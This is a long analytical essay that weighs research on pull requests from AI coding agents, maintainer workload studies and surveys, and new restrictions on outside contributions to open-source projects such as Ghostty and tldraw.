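Even in May the load was very uneven. Ten projects received nearly half of the reports, while 53 of the 112 received only one or two. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, told Axios that a maintainer might spend two to eight hours on a report. At that rate, one or two reports would take two to sixteen hours. A company's security team would hardly notice that, but it could use up most of a lone volunteer's spare time for the month.

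## Studies of pull requests written by coding agents

Seuros's fourth claim is that maintainers reject most agentic pull requests because they have too much to review. Apache's figures cannot test this because they count vulnerability reports. Pull requests to public projects, however, record who opened them, what people said about them and how they ended, and several research teams have now read hundreds of rejected ones. Nearly all of these teams used the same dataset.

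### The AIDev dataset

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a collection of 932,791 pull requests submitted to 116,211 repositories up to 1 August 2025 by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, for which Li and colleagues also gathered comments, reviews and code changes. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) notes that this selection removes abandoned and single-author repositories, where there is no maintainer to overwhelm.

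*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced the dataset, identifies each agent by a mark that a GitHub search can find. Codex, Copilot and Cursor use branches whose names begin with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/", Devin posts from its own account, and Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author. According to *AgenTag* (2026), Copilot and Devin open pull requests from dedicated bot accounts, so their labels do not depend on the pull request's text. The other three agents usually work through the account of a developer, who can rename the branch or delete the co-author line.

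AIDev therefore misses AI-written changes that people submit under their own names without such a mark, including anything they paste in from a chatbot. These may well include many of the contributions that maintainers complain about, since someone contributing to improve their CV has little reason to disclose an agent's help. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of commits (the saved changes that make up a pull request), shows how many commits a search for a single mark can miss. By November 2025, Claude Code's own account appeared on 28,154 commits, but all the detection methods together found 850,157. Comparisons with "human" pull requests have the same weakness, because these studies classify a pull request as human whenever no mark was found.

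The pull requests are also very unevenly spread. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, counts 404 repositories with at least ten agentic pull requests each, which together received 27,958 of the 33,596. The other 2,403 repositories received an average of just over two each in about seven months. So in early 2025 most of these projects were not receiving large numbers of agentic pull requests, or at least not detectable ones. But Codex had only come out in May, and volume was rising fast when the collection stopped. An earlier version of AIDev, which ended on 22 June, had 456,535 pull requests, and the total doubled in less than six weeks after that.

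### Where the 36% and 31% come from

Seuros's figures of 36% for bad code and 31% for workflow match those in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026), a short paper for a conference on mining software repositories. Peralta and colleagues took 11,048 closed agentic pull requests from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars and removed those with no human comments, which left 9,799. Projects had merged 6,179 of these (63%). The team sampled 353 of the rejected ones, and two people independently used the comments, test results and way each one closed to judge why it was rejected.

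They attributed 126 rejections (35.7%) to agent failures, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2%) had workflow causes: duplicates, superseded changes, inactivity, test submissions and pull requests sent in the wrong context. They could find no reason for the remaining 117 (33.1%).

Most of the workflow causes have little to do with a shortage of reviewers. Nobody meant the test submissions to be merged, and superseded changes were replaced by another version of the same work. Whoever closes a duplicate has looked at it closely enough to recognise it, though volume may play some part, since more submissions tend to produce more duplicates. Inactivity fits Seuros's reading best, because a pull request may go quiet when no maintainer has time for it, but its author may also have lost interest. Peralta and colleagues do not report how many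 of the 110 were inactive.

The workflow group is not a majority, so Seuros would need to count the unknown cases to reach one, and there is no evidence of why those failed. Seuros is right that clear code failures explain only a minority of cases, though some of the unknown cases may also have been code failures.

The workflow figure also depends heavily on Devin, which wrote 69 of the 110 pull requests. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, explain that Devin can automatically close its own inactive pull requests, and cite one that it closed after a week. Without Devin, Peralta's sample contains 200 rejections, of which 89 were agent failures and 41 had workflow causes. A different mix of agents would have given Seuros quite different percentages.

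Peralta and colleagues studied whether a rejection means that the agent did a bad job, and concluded that it often does not. They did not set out to measure overload. Their first filter removed pull requests with no human comments, which were about 15% of the rejected ones, and an overwhelmed maintainer would presumably leave many pull requests without comments. They also acknowledge that they had no measure of effort, such as how long reviews took or how many comments they needed. Without such a measure, the study cannot show that maintainers rejected anything because they had too much to review.

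### Rejections without a review

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) included pull requests that nobody had commented on, so its results are more directly relevant to Seuros's claim. The study started from all 33,596 pull requests in the smaller part of AIDev, and projects had merged 71.48% of them. Codex wrote about two-thirds of the 33,596. Projects merged 83% of its pull requests, compared with 51% of those from the other four agents combined.

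They then read 600 rejected pull requests, chosen to cover all five agents. Of these, 228 (38%) had received no meaningful human review, often because they sat idle for a long time or a bot closed them. Another 142 (23%) were duplicates, and 133 (22%) were rejected because of their code, including 99 that had failed automatic tests. Maintainers can reject changes that fail such tests without reading them, as curl does. Most of the rest were unwanted features or otherwise unsuitable, and 38 were no longer accessible.

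These unreviewed closures fit the essay's argument better than anything in Peralta's workflow group. If maintainers have more pull requests than they can review, they will leave some unread until a bot closes them. One maintainer in Ehsani's sample did complain about the amount of work, writing "This is a LOT to review", but Ehsani and colleagues classed that case as an unwanted feature, a category that made up only 4% of the sample.

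A pull request can also close without a review for several other reasons. A developer who has an agent attempt a fix, as Ruiz does at tldraw, may dislike the result and close it without explaining why. Nakashima and colleagues describe pull requests that the contributor opened and closed on the same day with no discussion, and others that were only experiments. One contributor wrote that they had just wanted to see how Copilot would handle a task. Colleagues may also have discussed a change outside GitHub. Some maintainers, including Homebrew's, who say they are coping, close unpromising submissions silently as a matter of policy.

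Pull requests written by people are also often rejected without feedback. Nakashima and colleagues read 109 rejected pull requests from each of the five agents and 109 that showed no sign of AI. They found no feedback in 69.0% of the agentic rejections and 62.4% of the human ones. With so few human rejections in the sample, a gap of under seven points could easily be due to chance. Weighting each agent by its actual number of rejections would raise the agentic figure to about 72%, but the gap would still be within the margin of error.

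A lack of response is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that agents have overwhelmed maintainers. Agentic pull requests may still take up so much of maintainers' time that human ones also go unread, which would raise both percentages. Telling these explanations apart would require figures from the same projects before agents arrived, which Nakashima's sample lacks. Nakashima's paper does cite earlier research by Gousios and colleagues on 350 unmerged pull requests, which found that problems of coordination and communication mattered more than faulty code. Maintainers evidently had many reasons for rejecting working code before agents started contributing.

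Nakashima and colleagues also have the only category directly about the difficulty of reviewing, for pull requests that were too large to review properly. It covers eight agentic pull requests, seven of them by Claude Code, and no human ones. Those eight are 1.5% of all agentic rejections and about 5% of the agentic rejections with any feedback. The true share could be higher, because overloaded maintainers may be the least likely to write down their reasons. In a single case, a project's owner rejected the code because AI had written it, and gave it a "SLOP" label.

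Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, looked only at bug fixes and found that projects had rejected 46.41% of those by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The study left out Codex because its label does not show how much of a fix the agent wrote. Leaving it out raises the rejection rate considerably, since Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 82% of Codex's fixes. Abujadallah and colleagues read 306 of the rejected fixes and found no clear reason for rejecting 151. Inactivity accounted for 53 (17.3%), and their example is a notice about seven days without activity that closely matches Devin's.

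They also counted comments, a rough measure of the attention each fix received. Rejected fixes had a median of between 1 and 4.5 comments, depending on the reason for rejection, while merged fixes had a median of 2. The rejected fixes therefore drew about as much discussion as the merged ones, which suggests that maintainers didn't mostly ignore them. This fits Seuros's broader complaint, because time spent discussing a rejected fix brings a project little benefit. But the comment counts don't measure how long anyone spent reading the code.

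The four studies used overlapping data and still reached very different figures:

| Study | Agentic rejections read | No review or no visible reason | Put down to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33% | 36% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 38% | 22% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues (fixes only) | 306 | 49% | 17% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 69% | about 2% |

Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers accepted as a reason. Peralta and colleagues counted a failing test as evidence of an agent failure even if nobody mentioned it, while Nakashima and colleagues relied on the discussion. If somebody closed a pull request without comment after it failed its tests, it could count as an agent failure in the first study and as unexplained in the second. Any single percentage quoted from this research, including the one Seuros quotes, therefore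 depends partly on how the researchers classified pull requests that were closed without explanation.

### Insiders and strangers

All these counts mix pull requests from a project's own developers with those from strangers, and Russo offers the best breakdown. In 317 repositories with plenty of both agentic and human pull requests, Russo looked up how the person who had started the agent was related to the project:

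| Relation to the project | Agentic pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or member | 43.8% | 27.8% |
| Collaborator or contributor | 32.1% | 67.4% |
| Outsider | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Not identified | about 20% | none |

Almost all the unidentified cases were Devin's. Among the remaining agentic pull requests, owners and members started more than half, and outsiders started fewer than one in twenty.

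The true share of outsiders is probably higher. A "contributor" on GitHub is somebody whose code the project has already accepted. If Russo's data show each person's status at the time of collection, a stranger whose first pull request was merged would already count as a contributor. Russo also included only repositories with at least ten agentic pull requests, which favours projects whose own developers use agents. More than half of these repositories contained a file of instructions for agents, so somebody on the project had set up an agent. Only seven of 316 had a written policy on AI contributions in force when an agentic pull request arrived.

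The speed of merging also suggests that insiders submitted much of this work. Russo found that 57.7% of the merged pull requests in the smaller part of AIDev were merged within six minutes of being opened. Only 39.7% of all pull requests in that part drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's. Maintainers are unlikely to regularly read and accept strangers' changes that quickly. More likely, developers were merging what their own agents had just written, or bots were merging it for them.

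Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) compared experienced and less experienced developers in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* They ranked 1,701 developers by how many of a project's pull requests each had written or reviewed, and called roughly the top fifth "core" and the rest "peripheral". Projects accepted 72.8% of the core developers' agentic pull requests and 72.3% of the peripheral developers'.

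But the similar acceptance rates are weak evidence about strangers' pull requests, because the "peripheral" developers in this study were not necessarily strangers to the projects. In 6,337 of the 6,819 accepted pull requests (93%), the developer who gave the agent its task also merged the result, which only people with permission to change a project's code can do. Cynthia and colleagues had also removed anyone with no pull requests from before 2025, and anyone who had used agents in more than one of the repositories. These steps are sensible in a study of experience, but they exclude newcomers and people who send AI-written changes to dozens of projects, as Ruiz suspected some of tldraw's contributors of doing.

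Insiders' use of agents would explain much about the rejections. Duplicates and superseded changes are normal when a team tries several versions of the same work. One pull request in Ehsani's sample was closed because another had combined all the related changes, which sounds like a team tidying up its own work. In Nakashima's data, projects merged 86% of Codex's closed pull requests and 83% of human ones. Developers may have been approving their own work, so the higher rate for Codex doesn't necessarily mean that it writes better code than people do.

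None of the studies that read through rejected pull requests reports results separately for strangers, so they don't show how often maintainers reject a stranger's agentic pull request, or why. Averages can also hide projects that are struggling. Russo found that the variance between repositories in the tendency to reject was 2.4 times as large for agentic pull requests as for human ones. At a repository one standard deviation slower than average, an agentic pull request that would normally wait several hours took about 2.8 times as long, compared with 2.2 times for a human one. The sender's relation to the project explained only about a tenth of the differences in rejection. A project like Godot could therefore be struggling in the way Seuros describes even though the typical project in AIDev merges its own agents' work within minutes.

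### Larger volumes and newer models

AIDev's main release ends five months before the January 2026 restrictions that Seuros set out to explain. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) uses an expanded version, which has 71,677 pull requests from six agents but ends in October 2025. The studies of rejections therefore describe agents as they were in early and mid-2025, some only weeks after their release.

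Agents have become much more common since then. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 2,830,284 agentic pull requests, three times as many as AIDev. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate by Robbes and colleagues that 22 to 29% of more than 120,000 repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026. In the projects covered by the census of commits, the share of non-bot commits attributed to AI rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. This growth fits Seuros's account of rising volume, but none of these figures measures how much of the work came from outsiders.

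The mix of agents has also changed. Claude Code wrote only 459 of the 33,596 pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues studied, a little over 1%. In the census, it accounts for half of the commits attributed to AI between December 2025 and April 2026. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found nearly 7.8 million commits with Claude as co-author in the first 13 months after the tool's release. What researchers know about rejected agentic code therefore comes mostly from Codex, Devin and Copilot, and they know little about rejected code from Claude Code, which has since become the most visible agent.

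*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) followed pull requests a little longer, to 20 November 2025. Projects merged 77% of the agentic pull requests in 489 popular Python repositories (7,293 of 9,428). The chance of merging stayed fairly stable across four equal parts of each repository's period of agent use. The 2,275 merged agentic pull requests examined for bugs were no more likely to introduce them than the same number of merged human ones. These results are evidence against a collapse in code quality, at least among merged changes.

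It is harder to judge whether agents supply the tests a reviewer would want. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) compared 1,454 pairs of agentic and human pull requests from the same repositories, using a language model to judge most of the evidence that somebody had checked each change. The agents did better, although Dautovi and Wu had expected them to do worse. But the method agreed with human labels at most 60% of the time, well below their 80% minimum, and the two human raters often disagreed with each other. Dautovi and Wu suggest that the model was partly responding to how a pull request was presented. A well-organised AI-written description could mislead a maintainer in the same way.

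The most recent data come from *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026), an October study of pull requests opened through September 2026. Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on pull requests by coding agents in 2,034 repositories, and counted how often the reviewer mentioned existing code that the pull request had not changed. To write such a comment, a reviewer has to know more than the diff shows. In one example, an agent had changed some documentation, and the reviewer pointed out that people more often used a different function, defined elsewhere in the project.

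About 6.5% of the comments mentioned outside code in this way, and the true share is probably higher because Farrag's method misses many references. The odds of such a mention rose by 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, which would take the share from 6.5% to about 8.6%. Human pull requests showed a similar pattern. Reviewers thus seem to need somewhat more knowledge in large projects, whether or not an agent wrote the change. The study covers only pull requests that received a review comment, so it cannot measure how many went unread.

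Farrag's figures also suggest that Russo may have undercounted outsiders. Of the reviewer comments on Claude Code pull requests, 43% were on pull requests whose author was an owner, member or collaborator of the project. The share was 38% for Codex and 51% for Cursor. The remaining authors include regular contributors as well as strangers, so the share of outsiders could still be small, but Farrag's data allow for a larger share than Russo's. Farrag also cites research by Bhavnagri in which more popular repositories merged agentic pull requests less often. This may be because popular projects attract more strangers, though they may also have higher standards.

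Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, come closer to measuring review capacity. They studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. This could mean that reviewers cannot keep up, but it could also mean that they leave routine checks to AI tools or have less to say about each line because agents write longer code.

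## Workload studies and surveys of maintainers

Ideally, researchers would test whether AI has overloaded maintainers by comparing how much reviewing the same people did before and after the tools arrived. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa et al., 2025) came fairly close to this for the first version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code while a programmer typed.

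### Reviewing before and after Copilot

Copilot's preview version, released in June 2021, officially supported only five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. Xu and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to compare 1,660 Microsoft-owned repositories written mainly in those languages with 1,095 in other languages, such as Java and C, from July 2020 to July 2022. For example, if activity grew by 10% in the supported languages and by 4% in the others, the researchers would attribute the extra six percentage points to Copilot. The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without Copilot.

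They also followed 1,699 individual contributors. The quarter who had made the most commits before Copilot, whom they call core contributors, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests afterwards and made 19% fewer commits. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more follow-up changes after the first submission.

This is the pattern Seuros describes, but on a small scale. A core contributor who used to review 50 pull requests a month would now review about 53. The statistical evidence for that increase is weak. Xu and colleagues counted reviews, not hours, so they could not tell whether each review took longer.

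The fall in core contributors' own commits is larger but harder to trust. The paper gives it as 42.9% in one place, and part of it may have nothing to do with Copilot. Xu and colleagues chose the core group for having made many commits in the first year, and people's activity tends to move back toward its usual level after an unusually busy or quiet period. The model has no separate term for how core contributors in the comparison languages changed over the same months, so its estimate of Copilot's effect may include some of this shift. The shift doesn't easily explain the extra reviewing, because people who become less active on a project would normally review less too.

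The study is also weak evidence about contributions from strangers, because during the preview Copilot was available mainly to employees of Microsoft and GitHub and to some maintainers of popular projects. Xu and colleagues could not see which contributors used it, so they used programming language as a proxy. The data end in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released. At most, they found that helping some people write code faster gives their experienced colleagues more to review.

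*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024), another study of Copilot, found a different result for core developers. Their code contributions rose by 6.1%, and the time spent on coordination before acceptance rose by 6.7%. In both studies, more code brought more work to get it accepted, but only the first found that experienced developers wrote less as a result. In the second, core developers' contributions merged within ten days rose by 5.8%, almost as much as contributions overall, so reviewers seem to have kept up.

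The newest figures come from *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), which followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and compared each engineer's output across weeks. In the weeks when they used Copilot most, engineers completed an estimated 40.5% more pull requests than in weeks without it, for the same amount of time spent coding. This increase is far larger than the Copilot studies found in 2021 and 2022, and it suggests that there may now be much more code to review.

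Microsoft can spread that extra reviewing by asking engineers who produce more pull requests to review more of other people's. An open-source project can't require that of a stranger, who can submit ten pull requests without ever reviewing one.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

AI-written code can also make work for maintainers after they merge it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that had adopted the AI code editor Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It dated each adoption from the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file.

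In the first month, the projects with Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but after two months the gain had disappeared. The code's complexity rose by 41% and warnings from static analysis (programs that look for likely faults without running the code) rose by 30%, and both increases lasted longer. He and colleagues also found that projects slowed down later as these problems accumulated.

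A burst of easily produced code can therefore leave a project with more code to maintain and no lasting gain in speed. This supports Seuros's idea that AI has made code easier to write without making it equally easy to maintain. Hao He and colleagues call quality assurance a major bottleneck, but they inferred this from the state of the code and did not measure anyone's working time.

Their projects are also unlike curl or Godot. The median project had three contributors, 51 stars and 18 pull requests in its whole history. The configuration file shows that somebody on the project chose to use Cursor, so the extra code probably came mostly from the project's own developers.

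METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run randomised trials with experienced open-source developers. He et al. cite one in which AI tools from early 2025 did not help the developers finish their everyday tasks faster. Such trials measure how quickly people complete their own work, not how many submissions arrive from strangers or how long it takes to check them. AI could make maintainers faster at programming and still leave them with too many pull requests to handle.

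Researchers have to rely on indirect signs of AI use, such as languages and configuration files, partly because developers rarely record it. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) searched more than 250,000 repositories for explicit mentions of AI use and found 1,292, in 156 repositories. None of these studies identifies strangers' AI submissions or times the people reviewing them, and both would be needed to measure the work those submissions cause.

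### The Linux Foundation survey

Researchers can at least use surveys to ask maintainers directly about outside submissions. In October 2026, the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, published a survey of the 234 contributors and maintainers mentioned earlier. Rudra (2026) notes in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that the software company Red Hat paid for it.

ITmedia's Japanese news report *「PRの25％はゴミコードだが、生成AIはOSS参加の障壁を下げた」* says that 59% of maintainers, and 69% of those on large projects, reported an increase in contributions since the rise of generative AI. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026), the foundation's own summary, puts the estimated share of AI slop at 25% of incoming pull requests overall and 31% on projects with more than 50 contributors. Carter, who heads the foundation's research, describes these pull requests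 as both low-quality and AI-generated, so the figure is closer to the usual meaning of slop than Help Net Security's looser wording suggested.

Maintainers of large projects also had more trouble with reviewing, and 64% of them said that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened review cycles, often because a submission looked clean but didn't fit the project's design or lacked proper tests. Burnout was their main concern about AI-assisted work, while maintainers of smaller projects still worried most about code quality. This ranking of concerns doesn't show how many maintainers are burnt out.

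Having more people may not help a large project absorb extra work, because most of its contributors may not be reviewers and its fame attracts more strangers. Axios and HackerOne's comparison of curl with other projects also suggested a link between fame and slop, so this survey is not the only evidence for it.

Other survey answers count against Seuros's assumption that review capacity has not grown. 77% of maintainers said they used AI, for example to summarise complicated code or look for bugs. Help Net Security reports that people who use AI think it cuts their reviewing time by more than 40%. If that is right, a maintainer could review about two-thirds more pull requests in the same number of hours. For maintainers, Carter gives smaller savings of about a quarter of the time spent on technical discussions and on evaluating proposals. Saving a quarter of the time on all their work would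 let them handle only about a third more.

The survey results don't show whether volume has grown by more than this, because 59% is the share of maintainers who saw an increase, not the size of the increase. People's estimates of their own time savings may also be wrong. The savings shrink on difficult work, with 21% of respondents saying AI made highly complex tasks take longer.

Maintainers called a quarter of pull requests slop, but 61% of contributors said they checked AI-written code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it, and only 5% admitted to little or no checking. Both reports could be accurate if careless contributors submit more pull requests. If that 5% each sent a little over six times as many as everyone else, which is easy to do with an agent, they would account for a quarter of the total. The remaining third of contributors presumably do some checking, but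 some of their work may be slop too.

Most maintainers (71%) agreed that AI makes it easier to join a project, which partly supports GitHub's point that the old barriers also kept capable people out. But 46% thought new contributors would need more mentoring. Carter reports that 22% thought they would need less, while ITmedia puts the figure at 32%. More than half (53%) disagreed that AI had improved trust in their community, and 12% agreed. This doesn't necessarily mean that trust has declined, since maintainers who had noticed no change would also disagree.

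### Who answers a survey like this

The Linux Foundation's *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development* was open to anyone with the link. It was meant for open-source contributors and maintainers, whether or not they used AI, and was expected to take 15 to 20 minutes. Participants received a discount on the foundation's training courses and certification exams. The survey was available in English, Chinese and Japanese.

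People who volunteer for such a survey may differ from those who don't. Among maintainers, it is hard to tell which way this skews the results, because those who are furious about slop have a reason to respond, but those who are overwhelmed may not have 20 minutes to spare. The bias is easier to guess among contributors. People who send AI-written changes to dozens of projects they have never used probably have little interest in a long questionnaire about open source, so the 61% who check everything is likely higher than the share among contributors in general.

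The sample is also small, especially for large projects. If 60 of the 234 respondents maintained large projects, the margin of error on the 64% of them who reported longer reviews would be about 12 percentage points, even if the foundation had picked respondents at random. The difference between 25% and 31% slop could also be partly due to chance.

Maintainers were also estimating, and they can only count the slop they recognise. Larson, quoted by the software analyst firm RedMonk, worries that maintainers who deal with false reports in isolation may not know that AI-generated reports are common, and may waste a lot of time on one before they realise what it is. Such maintainers would underestimate how much slop they receive, while others may be too quick to blame AI. The survey did not ask for identifying information, so nobody can check a respondent's answers against the pull requests their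 project received.

The survey is still useful evidence that the complaints go beyond the handful of projects on Seuros's list. Comparisons within it are more reliable than the overall percentages, because the foundation recruited people from large and small projects in the same way. But 25% shouldn't be read as the share of slop in open source as a whole.

### The 60% who are unpaid

Seuros's statement that about 60% of maintainers are unpaid matches a 2024 survey of about 440 maintainers by Tidelift, an open-source support company. CNews' *Всемирный Open Source в беде* (2024), a Russian news report from that September, says that 60% of respondents described the work as an unpaid hobby and 12% earned more than half of their income from it.

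In the same survey, 60% of maintainers also said they had considered quitting. They are not necessarily the same people as the 60% who are unpaid, but CNews treats them as one group in its opening, as if all the unpaid maintainers were about to leave. *Is AI Killing Open Source Software*, a later blog post, repeats both figures without dating either.

Tidelift's survey came out when the confirmed rate at curl had only begun to fall. In it, 48% of maintainers already felt unappreciated, 43% complained of added stress and 39% complained of users' excessive expectations. AI slop can hardly have been the main cause of any of this. The figures therefore support Seuros's premise that maintainers had little time to spare before the surge in AI contributions, but they are not evidence that AI has made things worse.

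Among paid maintainers, 82% could spend at least 20 hours a week on their projects, compared with no more than 8% of volunteers. Pay may not fully explain the difference, since people who already work long hours on a project may be more likely to find someone to pay them. The share of maintainers who are unpaid may be lower on the large projects that report the most slop, because companies that depend on those projects have more reason to employ their maintainers.

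Newer surveys have asked about burnout, but the answers are hard to compare. LeadDev reported in February 2026 that 26% of respondents to Intel's latest survey of the open-source community cited burnout as a challenge, while 36% named documentation and onboarding as their top challenge. In September, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reported a warning by ACM authors (the ACM is a society for computing professionals) that coding tools add review work while many projects lack reliable funding. Tidelift's two-year-old figure is still the one people cite for the share of maintainers who are unpaid.

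Seuros also cites an open letter that several foundations published in September 2025 about the cost of sustaining open source. The letter is a poor source for claims about maintainers because it is mainly about package registries, the services that distribute software for download. Registries need servers, bandwidth and staff. Sonatype, which runs the Java registry Maven Central, counted 9.8 trillion downloads from the four largest registries in a year, 67% more than the year before (Sonatype, 2026). In 2025, 86% of Maven Central's traffic came from cloud providers, largely because automated systems download the same packages repeatedly.

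AI probably adds to that traffic, and somebody has to pay for it. But traffic doesn't measure how much code maintainers have to review, because downloads require no review and 50 pull requests can swamp a maintainer without costing the registry anything. The letter supports Seuros's broader complaint that companies take open source for granted, but not the claim about review capacity.

### Hours per report

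Christopher Robinson's figure of two to eight hours per report, used earlier to gauge the load on Apache's projects, was more a supposition than a measurement. Axios quotes Robinson as saying that if a report takes a maintainer that long, the work becomes a burden. Robinson also estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month, whereas some projects now receive hundreds at once.

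On these numbers, a popular project would already have been spending 4 to 24 hours a week on reports before the increase. A batch of 200 reports would take 400 to 1,600 hours, or 10 to 40 full working weeks. No volunteer could do that, so maintainers who receive such batches must be checking most of the reports much faster or not at all.

Marty Haught's account of RubyGems suggests that maintainers can handle some reports much faster. He told LeadDev that 20 or 50 reports in a week could take a full day. If that means eight hours, each report takes about 10 to 24 minutes, even though many look valid at first glance.

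| Source of the estimate | Time per report | Time for 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson | 2 to 8 hours | 200 to 800 hours |
| Stenberg in July 2025, whole team | 1.5 to 12 hours | 150 to 1,200 hours |
| Haught | about 10 to 24 minutes | 16 to 40 hours |

The estimates differ so much partly because the reports themselves differ. Haught was describing months in which RubyGems received no valid reports, and a maintainer who has seen 30 bad ones in a week soon learns what to look for. Stenberg's figure covers a whole team, and curl is written in C, where ruling out a memory error can take real effort. Multiplying a project's reports by a single number of hours, as in the earlier model, which used three, is likely to give an answer that is wrong by a large factor for some projects.

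Better reports take longer to check, so they should also move a project up the table. In April 2026, Stenberg polled maintainers on the social network Mastodon. Those who answered, from more than two dozen projects, said they were getting more security reports and better ones.

Stenberg called the poll unscientific. Maintainers who had noticed no change had little reason to reply, and nobody knows how many saw the question, so the result can't be turned into a percentage. The poll does show that curl was not alone. Apache's monthly counts also rose steeply that spring.

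Stenberg's poll asked about security reports and the Linux Foundation's survey asked about code, so the poll is compatible with the survey's finding that maintainers still called a quarter of pull requests slop six months later. Finding a real flaw with AI has become fairly easy, and it doesn't require knowing what the maintainers want the software to become. Someone proposing a new feature needs to know this, and a better model can't supply that knowledge if the maintainers have never written it down.

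## Restrictions on outside contributions, and whether they are lifted

Seuros's fifth claim is that the projects that restricted contributions in January 2026 will not reopen. *OpenSourceShit Part 4* supports this by contrasting them with four companies that changed their licences, two of which later returned to open-source terms.

### Licences that closed and reopened

MongoDB was the first of the four to change its licence. In October 2018 it adopted the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which was aimed at cloud providers. It asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence but later withdrew the request, and Debian, Red Hat and Fedora stopped distributing MongoDB. Elastic adopted the SSPL in 2021, alongside a licence of its own. HashiCorp changed its licence in 2023, and Redis did so in March 2024. Elastic added an open-source licence, the AGPL, in August 2024, and Redis added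 it in May 2025.

Amazon was MongoDB's opponent as well as Elastic's, yet Seuros reports no reopening at MongoDB in almost eight years. Elastic and Redis did not return to their original terms, which were the Apache licence for Elastic and a BSD licence for Redis. Both licences let a cloud provider keep its changes private. Bleasel (2026) explains in *The value of open source* that the AGPL lets anyone host the code as long as they share their changes. Adopting it gave the two companies some protection while their software still counted as open source. If that is a reopening, then so is letting strangers contribute again under new conditions.

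Elastic took more than three years to return and Redis about fourteen months. The January restrictions were only about six months old when Seuros was writing, and still less than a year old in December 2026.

The comparison is also weak for a more basic reason. A licence governs what people may do with the code they receive, while a contribution rule governs what they may send back. Companies have sometimes reversed licence restrictions, but that is weak evidence about whether projects will lift restrictions on contributions.

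Seuros says the source code itself is staying open, which is mostly true. One exception is Cal.com, a scheduling tool that closed its source in April 2026. The company argued that AI vulnerability scanners had made open code too useful to attackers, though it left a smaller version under an open licence. Bleasel notes that Discourse, which makes forum software, publicly disagreed a few days later and kept its source open.

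### The January 2026 list

*OpenSourceShit Part 1* names five organisations that supposedly restricted contributions in the first three weeks of January. Only Ghostty and tldraw clearly did so that month.

| Organisation | Rule | Date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghostty | AI-written code only for accepted issues or from maintainers | Late January 2026 | Poor contributions |
| tldraw | Closes every outside pull request automatically | January 2026 | Poor contributions, and doubt about the value of outside code |
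| NetBSD | AI-written code needs the core team's written approval | Apparently 2024 | Copyright |
| QEMU | No code if the project knows or suspects that AI was involved | Apparently 2025 | Apparently copyright |
| Creative Commons | No AI-generated submissions | January 2026, according to Seuros | Costs of AI tools outweigh benefits |

In August 2025 Ghostty, a terminal program created by Mitchell Hashimoto, began requiring contributors to disclose any AI assistance. On 16 January 2026 Hashimoto wrote that he was close to allowing AI only for maintainers and accepted issues. RedMonk reports that he had adopted such a rule by late January, with a permanent ban for people who submit bad AI-generated code. Hashimoto called this "an anti-idiot stance", not an anti-AI one, and said that many of Ghostty's maintainers use AI every day.

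Seuros says the rule limits AI to approved issues from existing maintainers, which seems to merge two separate exceptions. In RedMonk's version, an outsider could still submit AI-written code for an issue the maintainers had accepted.

In February, Hashimoto released Vouch, a system that lets people contribute only after trusted maintainers vouch for them. codenote.pages.dev's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* classifies Ghostty's use of Vouch as a closure. Vouch is stricter than the January rule in that strangers need approval even for code they wrote by hand. But it also gives them a way to become contributors, and it doesn't require anyone to detect AI use.

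Seuros does not mention Vouch, although it had existed for months when the series was finished. The omission matters because Seuros predicts in Part 4 that Ghostty will never reopen, reasoning that a rejected sender loses nothing by trying again. Under Vouch, a sender must first persuade somebody to vouch for them, and a second attempt may be harder.

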